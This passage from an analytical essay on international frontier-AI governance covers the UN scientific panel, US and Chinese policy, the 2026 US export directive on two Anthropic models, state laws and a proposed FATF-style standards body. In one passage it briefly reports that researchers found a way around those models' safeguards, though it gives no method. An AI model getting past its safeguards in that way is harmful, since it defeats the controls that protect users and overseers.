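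Both points can be true. Evidence is most useful to lawmakers who are undecided or who have to win over undecided colleagues, and even the IPCC's much longer record gives little reason to expect it to do more. It may matter especially in countries where parliament has barely discussed frontier AI, because no ministry or company there has settled on a position yet, though these countries may also have the least power over developers.

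### Does universal membership weaken the result?

In the Center on International Cooperation article, Joris de Mooij argues that the Dialogue's central tension comes from its inclusiveness, which makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on anything more specific than what every member already accepts.

In Geneva, for example, Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in human rights law, as did the EU's and Australia's. But the statement from the Group of 77 and China, for which Uruguay had spoken in the General Assembly a few months earlier, didn't mention human rights. A group statement could just as easily leave out a sentence about halting the release of a dangerous model.

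Defenders of the UN process can fairly say that the panel's scientific findings don't need approval from the UN or any government, so no delegation can weaken them. The co-chairs also wrote their own summary and could record proposals that some governments disliked. This defense is less convincing for the New York session, where governments are meant to reach common understandings. A text acceptable to nearly everyone might endorse testing in general but is unlikely to name a compute threshold or require an audit.

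Even a weak text could give countries outside the OECD and the G7 the first agreed vocabulary that their own diplomats helped choose, and they may trust it more for that reason. But vocabulary has so far had little effect on which developers a law covers or what they have to do.

### Could politics cost the panel its credibility?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a difficult balance between government involvement and scientific independence. Nobody trusts the science if governments interfere too much, but governments may find the results irrelevant if scientists work in complete isolation.

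In the negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding it and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries rejected any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. Governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't settle how the panel would make its own rules. In the climate panel, a body of all the member states decides such matters.

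Critics can object that the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in a political vote, that the list had to represent every region, and that some members may have loyalties to a state or an employer. These concerns are reasonable, but they are about what might go wrong, and the panel's conduct since then is more reassuring. Its September brief bluntly questioned a leading American developer's training methods during the week when world leaders were in New York. A panel afraid of governments or technology companies would probably have covered only the cybersecurity failures.

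Isolation looks like the greater danger for now. Governments share some responsibility for the climate panel's summaries because they approve them, but no government shares responsibility for the AI panel's findings in that way. The United States, which has most of the computing power and many of the leading developers, voted against appointing the panel's members and can dismiss their work without contradicting anything it has signed.

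### Too early to find the panel's influence in national law

The UN panel and the Global Dialogue can't be the source of the duties in existing frontier AI laws, however closely some of those duties resemble what the panel now describes. The EU, South Korea, California and New York had all adopted their main rules before the panel published anything. The panel's preliminary report came out in the month Illinois's SB 315 became law, far too late for the panel to have influenced what legislators wrote. All of these legislatures voted before the Global Dialogue first met.

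The panel could have influenced bills drafted since July. A requirement for independent evaluation would be poor evidence of this by itself, because Illinois had already legislated for audits and the idea is common among researchers. A committee paper that quoted the panel's September brief to justify supervising how companies train agents would be much better evidence, because the panel had put unusual weight on training methods and few earlier laws deal with them.

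## How far do the United States and China follow international recommendations?

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. A recommendation could change the law of every other country and still leave most of that development untouched. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
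|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Both rows are approximate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted only 50 American and 30 Chinese models, from a February snapshot of a list that keeps growing. A model can also count as notable because researchers cite it often, so not all of these models are at the frontier. The figure for China's share of computing power may be too low, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's total. No plausible correction for these problems would give the rest of the world a large share.

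Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other governments can still require these companies to follow their rules as a condition of selling in their markets, as the EU does. But a developer's home government can also stop it from serving foreign customers at all, as the United States did in June 2026.

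### What Washington says about international bodies

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the second Trump administration listed the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among organisations that had proposed AI frameworks, and complained that too many such efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. The first Trump administration supported the OECD's AI principles in 2019.

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive", but offered to work with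 other countries to promote innovation.

When the United States voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, its delegate also objected to the Global Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, she urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, the Inquirer notes.

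This was a strong reaction to a panel that may not recommend a policy. Perhaps the administration thought that UN advice could eventually lead to UN rules, or that it would give other governments arguments for regulating American companies. Either concern would imply that a body without formal authority can have influence.

The United States still takes part in some international forums. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in July, mostly about AI adoption and economic growth. The United States also promotes its own non-binding texts. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. The G7 leaders' texts that month didn't mention the Hiroshima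 process, although officials had updated its reporting framework in May. The administration seems willing to use soft law when it can choose the contents.

### Where Executive Order 14409 came from

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this process authorises mandatory licensing.

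The events leading up to the order were mostly domestic. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials and helped persuade the White House to support some safety measures. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. On 21 May, Trump refused to sign it, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS News. The final version cut the period to 30 days.

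The voluntary approach also has a domestic explanation. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes a security executive who argued that existing law gave the president no obvious way to make companies submit their models. Only Congress could change that. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but told Roll Call that he wanted to go further and pass his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, which would make reporting and monitoring mandatory.

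### The June directive

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step, using export-control law to tell Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

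According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

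The department based the directive on its powers over emerging technologies and exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls this use of the law unprecedented, because the department had advised since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in return.

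### Did an international text play any part?

The order doesn't cite any international text, and Mayer Brown's account of the directive mentions only American law. Officials might still have borrowed an idea without naming its source, most likely voluntary testing before release. Several developers agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the United States announced an AI safety institute the same week. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

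But there was an earlier domestic source, the outside testing that leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023. The order also gives the main responsibility to the Treasury and the security agencies, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether the order's reviews will be connected to CAISI's evaluations.

Domestic security concerns explain both actions better. The International AI Safety Report described AI-assisted cyberattacks in February without prompting an order, whereas Trump signed one within two months of Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. International cooperation played a small part in testing Fable 5. Britain's AI Security Institute helped check the model's safeguards before release, but the Commerce Department still restricted it.

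The directive probably got more attention from other governments than most recommendations do. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting of AI policy specialists in July, where speakers said that many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances of continued access to American frontier models. Some also said that companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford.

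### State laws and federal attempts to override them

American frontier developers still face binding rules at the state level. Congress has not passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's law matters most for now, since it is already in force and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

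An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. In March 2026 it sent Congress a legislative framework for overriding state AI laws, but SecureWorld reported in June that the framework had not become law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention overriding state laws. The order also leaves out a national reporting standard for AI models, another idea the administration had been considering six months earlier.

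Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The administration will then find it harder to override state laws without offering something in return, such as federal duties for frontier developers. But Democrats will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house, to pass their own federal law. The election didn't change any state's rules, and the laws in New York and Illinois are still due to take effect in January.

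### Do the states fit multi-level governance theory?

According to multi-level governance theory, subnational governments sometimes bypass national ones, and California provides some support for this. Its legislators used the International AI Safety Report to defend SB 53 while the federal government was rejecting international governance of AI. The specialists at the July meeting also discussed how the law's incident-reporting rules draw on that report, and how California and New York had coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Looking only at US votes in the UN would miss these state-level developments.

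However, California's power to regulate comes from the US Constitution, not from an international body. In the regional policy that Marks studied, by contrast, European rules required national governments to share decisions with their regions. California could have passed SB 53 even if the international report had never existed, and it had no seat on the report's advisory panel. Its legislators read the published report and found it useful.

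The federal government can also take back control from the states. Congress could override the state laws, and the federal government has powers over exports and national security that states lack. In June it stopped a Californian company from offering two models, which California could not have done under SB 53. American federalism explains most of this division of power, although the theory is right that no single level controls everything.

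### China's own rules

China supports the UN's work on AI, but it had binding rules on AI before most of the international texts on frontier models appeared. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file their services with the country's internet regulator. One purpose of the rules is to control political content, which the OECD and G7 texts don't recommend. China also began requiring labels on some AI-generated content in January 2023, nine months before the G7 code included a similar recommendation.

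International influence is more likely in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers both frontier and more ordinary risks. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024, and version 2.0 followed a year later. The framework has no legal force of its own. It matches risks with measures for developers, service providers and users.

Version 2.0 divides risks into those within the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society and the environment. It also pays more attention to people losing control of AI and to its misuse in developing weapons. At the July meeting, some participants said that the international report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. Tanner and colleagues don't name the speakers or the law, so this is weak evidence. But the dates allow for some borrowing, because the framework's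 first version had only two main groups of risks, and the third, added in version 2.0, resembles the international report's systemic risks.

The framework cites as its source the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. China therefore wrote an international proposal and then presented its domestic framework as implementing it. The committee also published the framework in English, presumably so that foreign officials and standards experts would read it.

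The case for borrowing is slightly stronger among Chinese companies. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 of them signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Like the companies in Seoul, they promised to test their models for risks and be more open about them. But they could have learned these practices directly from American developers.

American conduct may also affect Chinese policy more than any recommendation does. Participants at the July meeting disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before there was evidence of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some thought recent American actions and frontier releases were already changing officials' views.

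### A Chinese alternative to existing bodies

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The United States skipped the leaders' meetings there. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it. No Western countries and few African countries took part.

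Chinese officials describe the new organisation as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation and build up their own AI industries. Participants at the July meeting thought it offered no clear commitments and that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing models that anyone can download. The organisation is starting with 29 countries, more than FATF did, but FATF's founders included the world's main financial centres, and banks later gave its lists economic weight. China has not yet attached any comparable benefit or penalty to the new organisation.

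China is also trying to shape international practice in other ways. In February 2026, its delegate to the General Assembly urged the UN panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In July, at a UN-backed summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. China is therefore more active in international AI bodies than the United States, but this is better evidence that it wants to influence recommendations than that it follows them.

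### A country with no leading developer

Peru has followed international texts much more closely. It signed up to the OECD's AI Recommendation in 2019 and passed an AI law in 2023. The law's definition of AI is almost an exact Spanish translation of the OECD's 2019 definition. In 2025 the government added a regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit scoring, much as the EU's AI Act does.

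Peru also had more to gain than the United States or China from following the OECD. The OECD opened membership talks with Peru in 2022, and it reviews candidates' laws and policies against its own standards before admitting them. Peru might have copied the OECD's definition even without the prospect of membership, to save work.

Peru's rules have little effect on frontier development. They don't set a compute threshold for training or require safety frameworks, and Peru has no frontier developer for such rules to cover. A count of countries that use OECD wording would include Peru, even though its law doesn't change how frontier models are trained.

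### Is influence greatest where there is least to regulate?

The examples of Peru, the United States and China suggest that recommendations have the most effect in countries with the least frontier development to regulate. But many countries without frontier developers have adopted very little, and a recommendation can't have much effect where the government has no officials to work on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

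California is an even clearer exception. It is home to most of the leading American developers, yet it used the OECD's definition and quoted the international report. Like Peru, it had already decided to legislate and then found an international text that made that easier. The federal government had no plan to legislate, and it turned to its own security agencies when Mythos alarmed it.

The pattern is stronger among national governments, since the United States and China, which have 90% of the computing power, seem to follow international texts least. But this may have more to do with their size than with their AI companies. The United States also departs from banking rules that its regulators helped negotiate, and few countries can ignore other governments as easily as the United States or China.

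South Korea helps separate the two explanations. It came third in Stanford HAI's count of notable models, with five, but is a much smaller power than the United States or China. Its AI law defines AI in terms close to the OECD's, which suggests that having developers doesn't by itself make a government resist international texts. Yet South Korea set its compute threshold without an international recommendation to follow, and its law doesn't require developers to publish the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul.

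## Would a new AI standards body without binding powers work better?

In *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2026) proposed an AI body without binding powers whose members would refuse to trade AI technology with countries that ignored its standards. No existing AI body can make such a threat, but a similar one helped the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) change money-laundering laws.

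An article in Fortune (2026) had already argued in May for copying FATF. It said nuclear arms control was a poor model because governments ran nuclear programmes at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

### How Trager's body would work

Governments would create the body through a declaration at a summit or a ministers' meeting, as the G7 did with FATF, so they wouldn't have to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Trager thinks they could do this within months. Members would then agree on safety standards, and each would write them into its own law. The standards could, for example:

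- ban models that pose severe biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure
- make developers accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations
- allow AI systems to develop their successors with little human involvement only under strict supervision, and only if people can stop the process

The body would assess countries, not companies. Laws are public, so its staff could read American statutes and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires incident reports. The body would certify countries that met the standards and list those that didn't. Members could then refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through a listed country. They could also stop selling that country advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. The Netherlands might withhold its lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and South Korea might withhold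 its memory systems.

Passing a law doesn't show that companies obey it, so Trager also wants information from inside the industry. According to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, companies that rent out computing power would examine activity on their systems and report violations, much as banks do under FATF's standards. If every member imposed the same duty, these companies wouldn't have to fear losing customers to less watchful rivals. Countries that followed the rules would get better access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals.

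The proposal builds on *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which set out a method called jurisdictional certification. A new organisation would certify a country's laws and regulators rather than its companies or models. National regulators would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The example threshold for models was 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's current figure and a hundredth of California's. Normally, only national regulators would deal with developers, so fewer foreign officials would see developers' secrets.

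Each government has a reason to leave trade penalties to others, since it would lose trade by imposing them while everyone would share the benefit. As one option, Trager and his co-authors suggested in the 2023 paper that a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. A member that kept trading with a listed country would then risk losing its own certificate. The 2026 essay calls for members to trade only with qualifying countries, but it mostly describes refusing to trade with other countries as a step members could take.

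### How aviation rules get their force

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, is one of Trager's models. The newsletter Regroup Playbook traces it to a 1944 conference of more than 50 countries in Chicago. The American delegates wanted airlines to compete freely, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this dispute, but the conference agreed on shared standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The resulting treaty, the Chicago Convention, created ICAO.

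ICAO's standards are binding by default, so a country is supposed to comply unless it opts out. ICAO's Council, made up of elected member countries, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless most of ICAO's member countries register their disapproval. A country that finds it impracticable to comply must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, which is known as filing a difference. When ICAO amends a standard, countries have 60 days to file one. A country that files a difference isn't bound on that point, but other countries can refuse to recognise licences and aircraft certificates that fall below the standard.

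This system would make governments' refusals of AI standards more visible. A government could accept nine standards and file a difference on the tenth, such as one on outside testing, and every other government would know what it had rejected. Governments can currently ignore most AI recommendations without telling anyone.

ICAO also audits national regulators. Its auditors work through a long list of questions about a country's aviation laws, the staff and powers of its regulator, and how the regulator licenses pilots and deals with safety problems. ICAO publishes the country's level of compliance. If the regulator can't properly oversee the country's airlines, airports or aircraft, ICAO can issue a warning called a significant safety concern, but it can't ground a plane.

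National governments can penalize countries that don't meet an international body's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators Category 1 if they meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and Category 2 if they don't. In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican partners' flights under their own flight codes. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, so a downgrade can also help companies from the country that issues it. Mexico amended its aviation laws and regained the higher rating in September 2023.

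Private companies add to this pressure. CFR's *Assuring Intelligence* reports that foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because insurers and business partners demanded them. AI developers might also adopt safety standards if insurers refused to cover untested models.

Aviation is still an imperfect model for Trager's proposal. ICAO rests on a binding treaty, so its members have a legal duty to file differences, which a summit declaration couldn't create. FATF is the closer legal precedent. A country can also turn away an aircraft more easily than an AI model, which people can download from almost anywhere. And governments in 1944 had a clear common interest in preventing crashes, while some governments today think a safety rule that slows their developers would help a rival.

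Regroup Playbook and Trager draw different lessons from Chicago. The newsletter proposes that an AI body agree on safety rules while governments settle export controls and access to computing power in separate deals. Trager would use trade in chips and computing power to enforce the safety rules. The newsletter's plan would probably be easier to agree on, but it would give a reluctant government much less reason to comply.

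### A country that refuses outside testing

Suppose a medium-sized country hosts one frontier developer and refuses to require third-party testing. The new body reads the country's laws, finds the gap and, if it copies FATF, gives the government a year to close it. The government does nothing, so the body lists the country. Members then ban the developer's products and stop selling the country advanced chips.

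Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer earns $4 billion a year in profit from member countries, and that testing and the delays it causes would cost $1 billion a year. The developer would be better off accepting tests as long as the members that enforced the list accounted for more than a quarter of that profit, even if other members ignored it. It would probably then ask its own government for a testing law. But the government might still refuse if it valued its independence or a military advantage more than the lost business.

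The members would also lose money. If their businesses had to spend an extra $2 billion on other models and their chip companies lost $1 billion in profit, members would lose $3 billion to impose a cost of $4 billion. That could be reasonable if the untested models were very dangerous. But the chip-exporting countries would bear a large part of the cost, while all members would share the gain in safety.

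The costs look very different if the country that refuses is the United States.

| Who pays | A medium-sized country refuses | The United States refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Lose most foreign sales and access to new chips | Lose foreign sales but keep a very large home market |
| Home government | Loses tax revenue and perhaps the developer | Loses tax revenue but can retaliate with tariffs and export controls |
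| Businesses and public services in member countries | Switch to other models at some cost | Lose many of the best models and much of their cloud computing |
| Chip and equipment makers in member countries | Lose a minor customer | Lose some of their largest customers |
| Countries outside the body | May get the developer's products more cheaply | May have to choose between American technology and members' markets |

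Members would have some leverage over the United States, even though it has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* points out that only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also rely on American military protection, and Washington could cut off their access to American models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Members would probably leave the United States off the list or soften the standard until the country met it.

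The body would also have to decide whose laws to assess. If it rated only federal law, it would miss state laws, which contain most of the binding rules that American frontier developers face.

Trager wants the United States and China to join rather than be forced to comply. According to Actualno, he would give both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt them from the rules. He expects certification to help them sell their technology abroad and sees signs that their leaders are becoming more worried. In November 2026, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint guardrails. But Lagardien (2026) reports in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI* that two months earlier Trump had posted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

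Consensus would give the United States and China each a veto. Either could block a standard on outside testing before anyone assessed it. They do sometimes agree on a text. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) notes that both supported a statement by G20 innovation ministers in September, but it mostly concerned subjects such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development, and required much less of them than a safety standard would.

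Trager would start without the United States and China if necessary. He argues that the body could still reduce risks from other countries, and that American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep their access to Europe, India, Japan and other large markets. This seems plausible, since companies already follow EU rules that the US government doesn't impose. But the body would then change the companies' conduct without changing American or Chinese law.

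### What others propose instead

Middle powers could put conditions on products without rating countries. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue for this in a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to combine their markets and let developers sell there only if they test their models before release and accept independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and develop a common agenda for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

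This plan wouldn't need new law in Washington or Beijing, because a developer could comply on its own. Members would only have to regulate sales within their borders, which they already have the authority to do. But the condition would be weakest for a model a developer used only for its own research, since members would have no sale to block. Trager's standards would cover such a model if the developer's home country adopted them.

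Governments made several other proposals at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Finland and Norway led the leaders' appeal for control of frontier AI, which more than 30 countries backed, according to Regroup Playbook. The appeal could help prepare for a body like Trager's, but its backers also urge governments to build on existing UN mechanisms. Agreeing to explore a new institution is also much easier than agreeing to restrict trade. Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting, while Türkiye wanted a UN convention.

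Singapore also proposed a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements. Governments adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992 and the Paris Agreement 23 years later. The ozone treaties moved faster, with a framework in 1985 and binding limits in 1987. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) favours a similar approach for AI that gives leading AI countries, middle powers and developing economies a voice.

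A framework convention could eventually create legal duties, but governments may be slow to ratify it, as they have been with the Council of Europe's AI convention. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* argues that every existing AI text is limited in scope, excludes some countries, lacks enforcement or has several of these faults. A universal treaty could include every country and still be limited in scope and lack enforcement.

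The most demanding option is a binding agency with inspectors. OpenAI's leaders have called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. The blog Continuations suggests that inspectors could track chips and visit data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear material and sites. These inspectors would learn much more than officials who only read laws.

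But Chatham House argues that neither leading power would currently accept enforceable agreements of this kind. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential models and training processes. The IAEA has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that even the nuclear treaty achieved much. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it took effect, and the article credits American protection with persuading most allies not to build their own. That count leaves out how many countries might have built weapons without the treaty. Even if the article is right, its argument works better against relying on a text alone than against backing one with penalties and benefits.

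The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted overlapping institutions instead of a single global body. The UN panel, the institutes' network and China's new organisation fit that prediction so far. A new standards body would have to compete with them for experts and attention.

### Objections to a new body

American critics object first to the loss of sovereignty. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacks the idea of an international committee that decides how fast American companies may develop AI. The Washington Examiner predicted that even a future progressive administration would be unlikely to surrender control of AI to a UN body. Trager's plan partly addresses this objection, because Congress would still write American law and the United States could veto the standards.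 A small country without a permanent seat has a stronger objection, since it might have to accept rules it didn't write or lose access to chips.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States would obey international AI rules because its courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed them. Reports from cloud companies might expose cheating in other countries, but a Chinese provider would be unlikely to report a secret government project to foreigners.

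Technical checks could reduce the need for countries to trust each other. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the United States to speed up work on tools for verifying international agreements. The researchers writing in Mint argue that training a model far beyond today's frontier would be hard to hide because it would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Technical checks might reveal such a training run, but they wouldn't show whether the developer had tested the model honestly. According to Actualno, Trager accepts that his standards body couldn't stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

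It is also unclear what the body would standardise. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but share no benchmark. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* warns that governments, companies and researchers increasingly use their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare. A standard that required every model to score below a certain level of biological risk would therefore be premature.

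The body could start with duties that don't depend on a precise score. It could ask countries to require incident reports, give outside testers access to models and make sure developers can shut a model down. Regroup Playbook suggests borrowing aviation's practice of separating accident investigations from legal liability, so that people report honest mistakes before they cause something worse. These duties would be useful even while scientists disagreed about thresholds, though they wouldn't settle when a model is too dangerous to release.

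Delay is a serious risk even when a law already exists. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the EU's unfinished standards helped delay its main rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. Frontier models can change a great deal in that time. Trager replies that FATF adopted rules against terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Frightened governments can act that quickly, but those rules were brief instructions about what to criminalise and report. Methods for testing an AI model would take longer to agree on and need more frequent revision.

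Leading companies could also use the body to protect themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a global standards body. For domestic oversight in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision Is*, he wants mandatory outside tests backed by legal power to block a release, while Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Both plans could improve safety, but large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than new competitors, and a regulator that depends on their money may hesitate to fail their models.

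Excluding the companies would create another problem, because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. Two of the 2023 paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft. The paper cites the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. An AI body could similarly let companies advise on tests while governments and independent experts made the decisions. This might limit capture, though officials who hoped to work for a developer later could still be reluctant to offend it.

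The trade penalties depend on a few countries that control chips and the machines that make them. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* notes that the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Other governments might suspect that a listing served American commercial interests, especially if Washington could veto its own listing. A listed country might also turn to China, whose new AI cooperation organisation has 38 members, according to Perfil.

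Control over chips may also provide less leverage over time. Pyzyk (2026) argues in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* that export controls help limit access to frontier AI but do much less to stop the spread of less advanced systems, because anyone can download open-weight models and engineers keep finding cheaper ways to run them. McFaul predicts in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries will use Chinese models if they cost less. Trade penalties could therefore still hurt a developer that needed huge numbers of chips to train its next model, but they would have less effect on a country that only wanted to use existing models.

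Trade law is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect human life or national security, as long as they aren't disguised protectionism. A government might have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. The argument is sensible, but nobody has tested it on AI, and the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

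### Is a trade penalty still influence without authority?

The body would have no formal authority over a listed country. The Dutch government would refuse to export the lithography machines, and the Indian government would block the imports, each under its own law. If the listed country then passed a testing law it would otherwise have rejected, the body would have had influence. As with FATF, a small country might fairly call this coercion.

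Whether the body had authority over its members would depend on how they used the list. If each member made its own assessment, as the FAA does with ICAO standards, the body would only be giving advice. But if Dutch law automatically banned chip-machine exports to every listed country, a decision by the body would change what ASML could legally sell, even if no Dutch minister had approved that particular ban. The Netherlands would then have given the body some of its formal authority and could take it back only by changing the law.

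Under the 2023 option, members would have to restrict trade to be certified. This would make trade restriction laws more likely, because a member that repealed its law could lose its certificate. A body that governments created with a non-binding declaration could therefore gain formal authority through its members' trade laws, without a new treaty.
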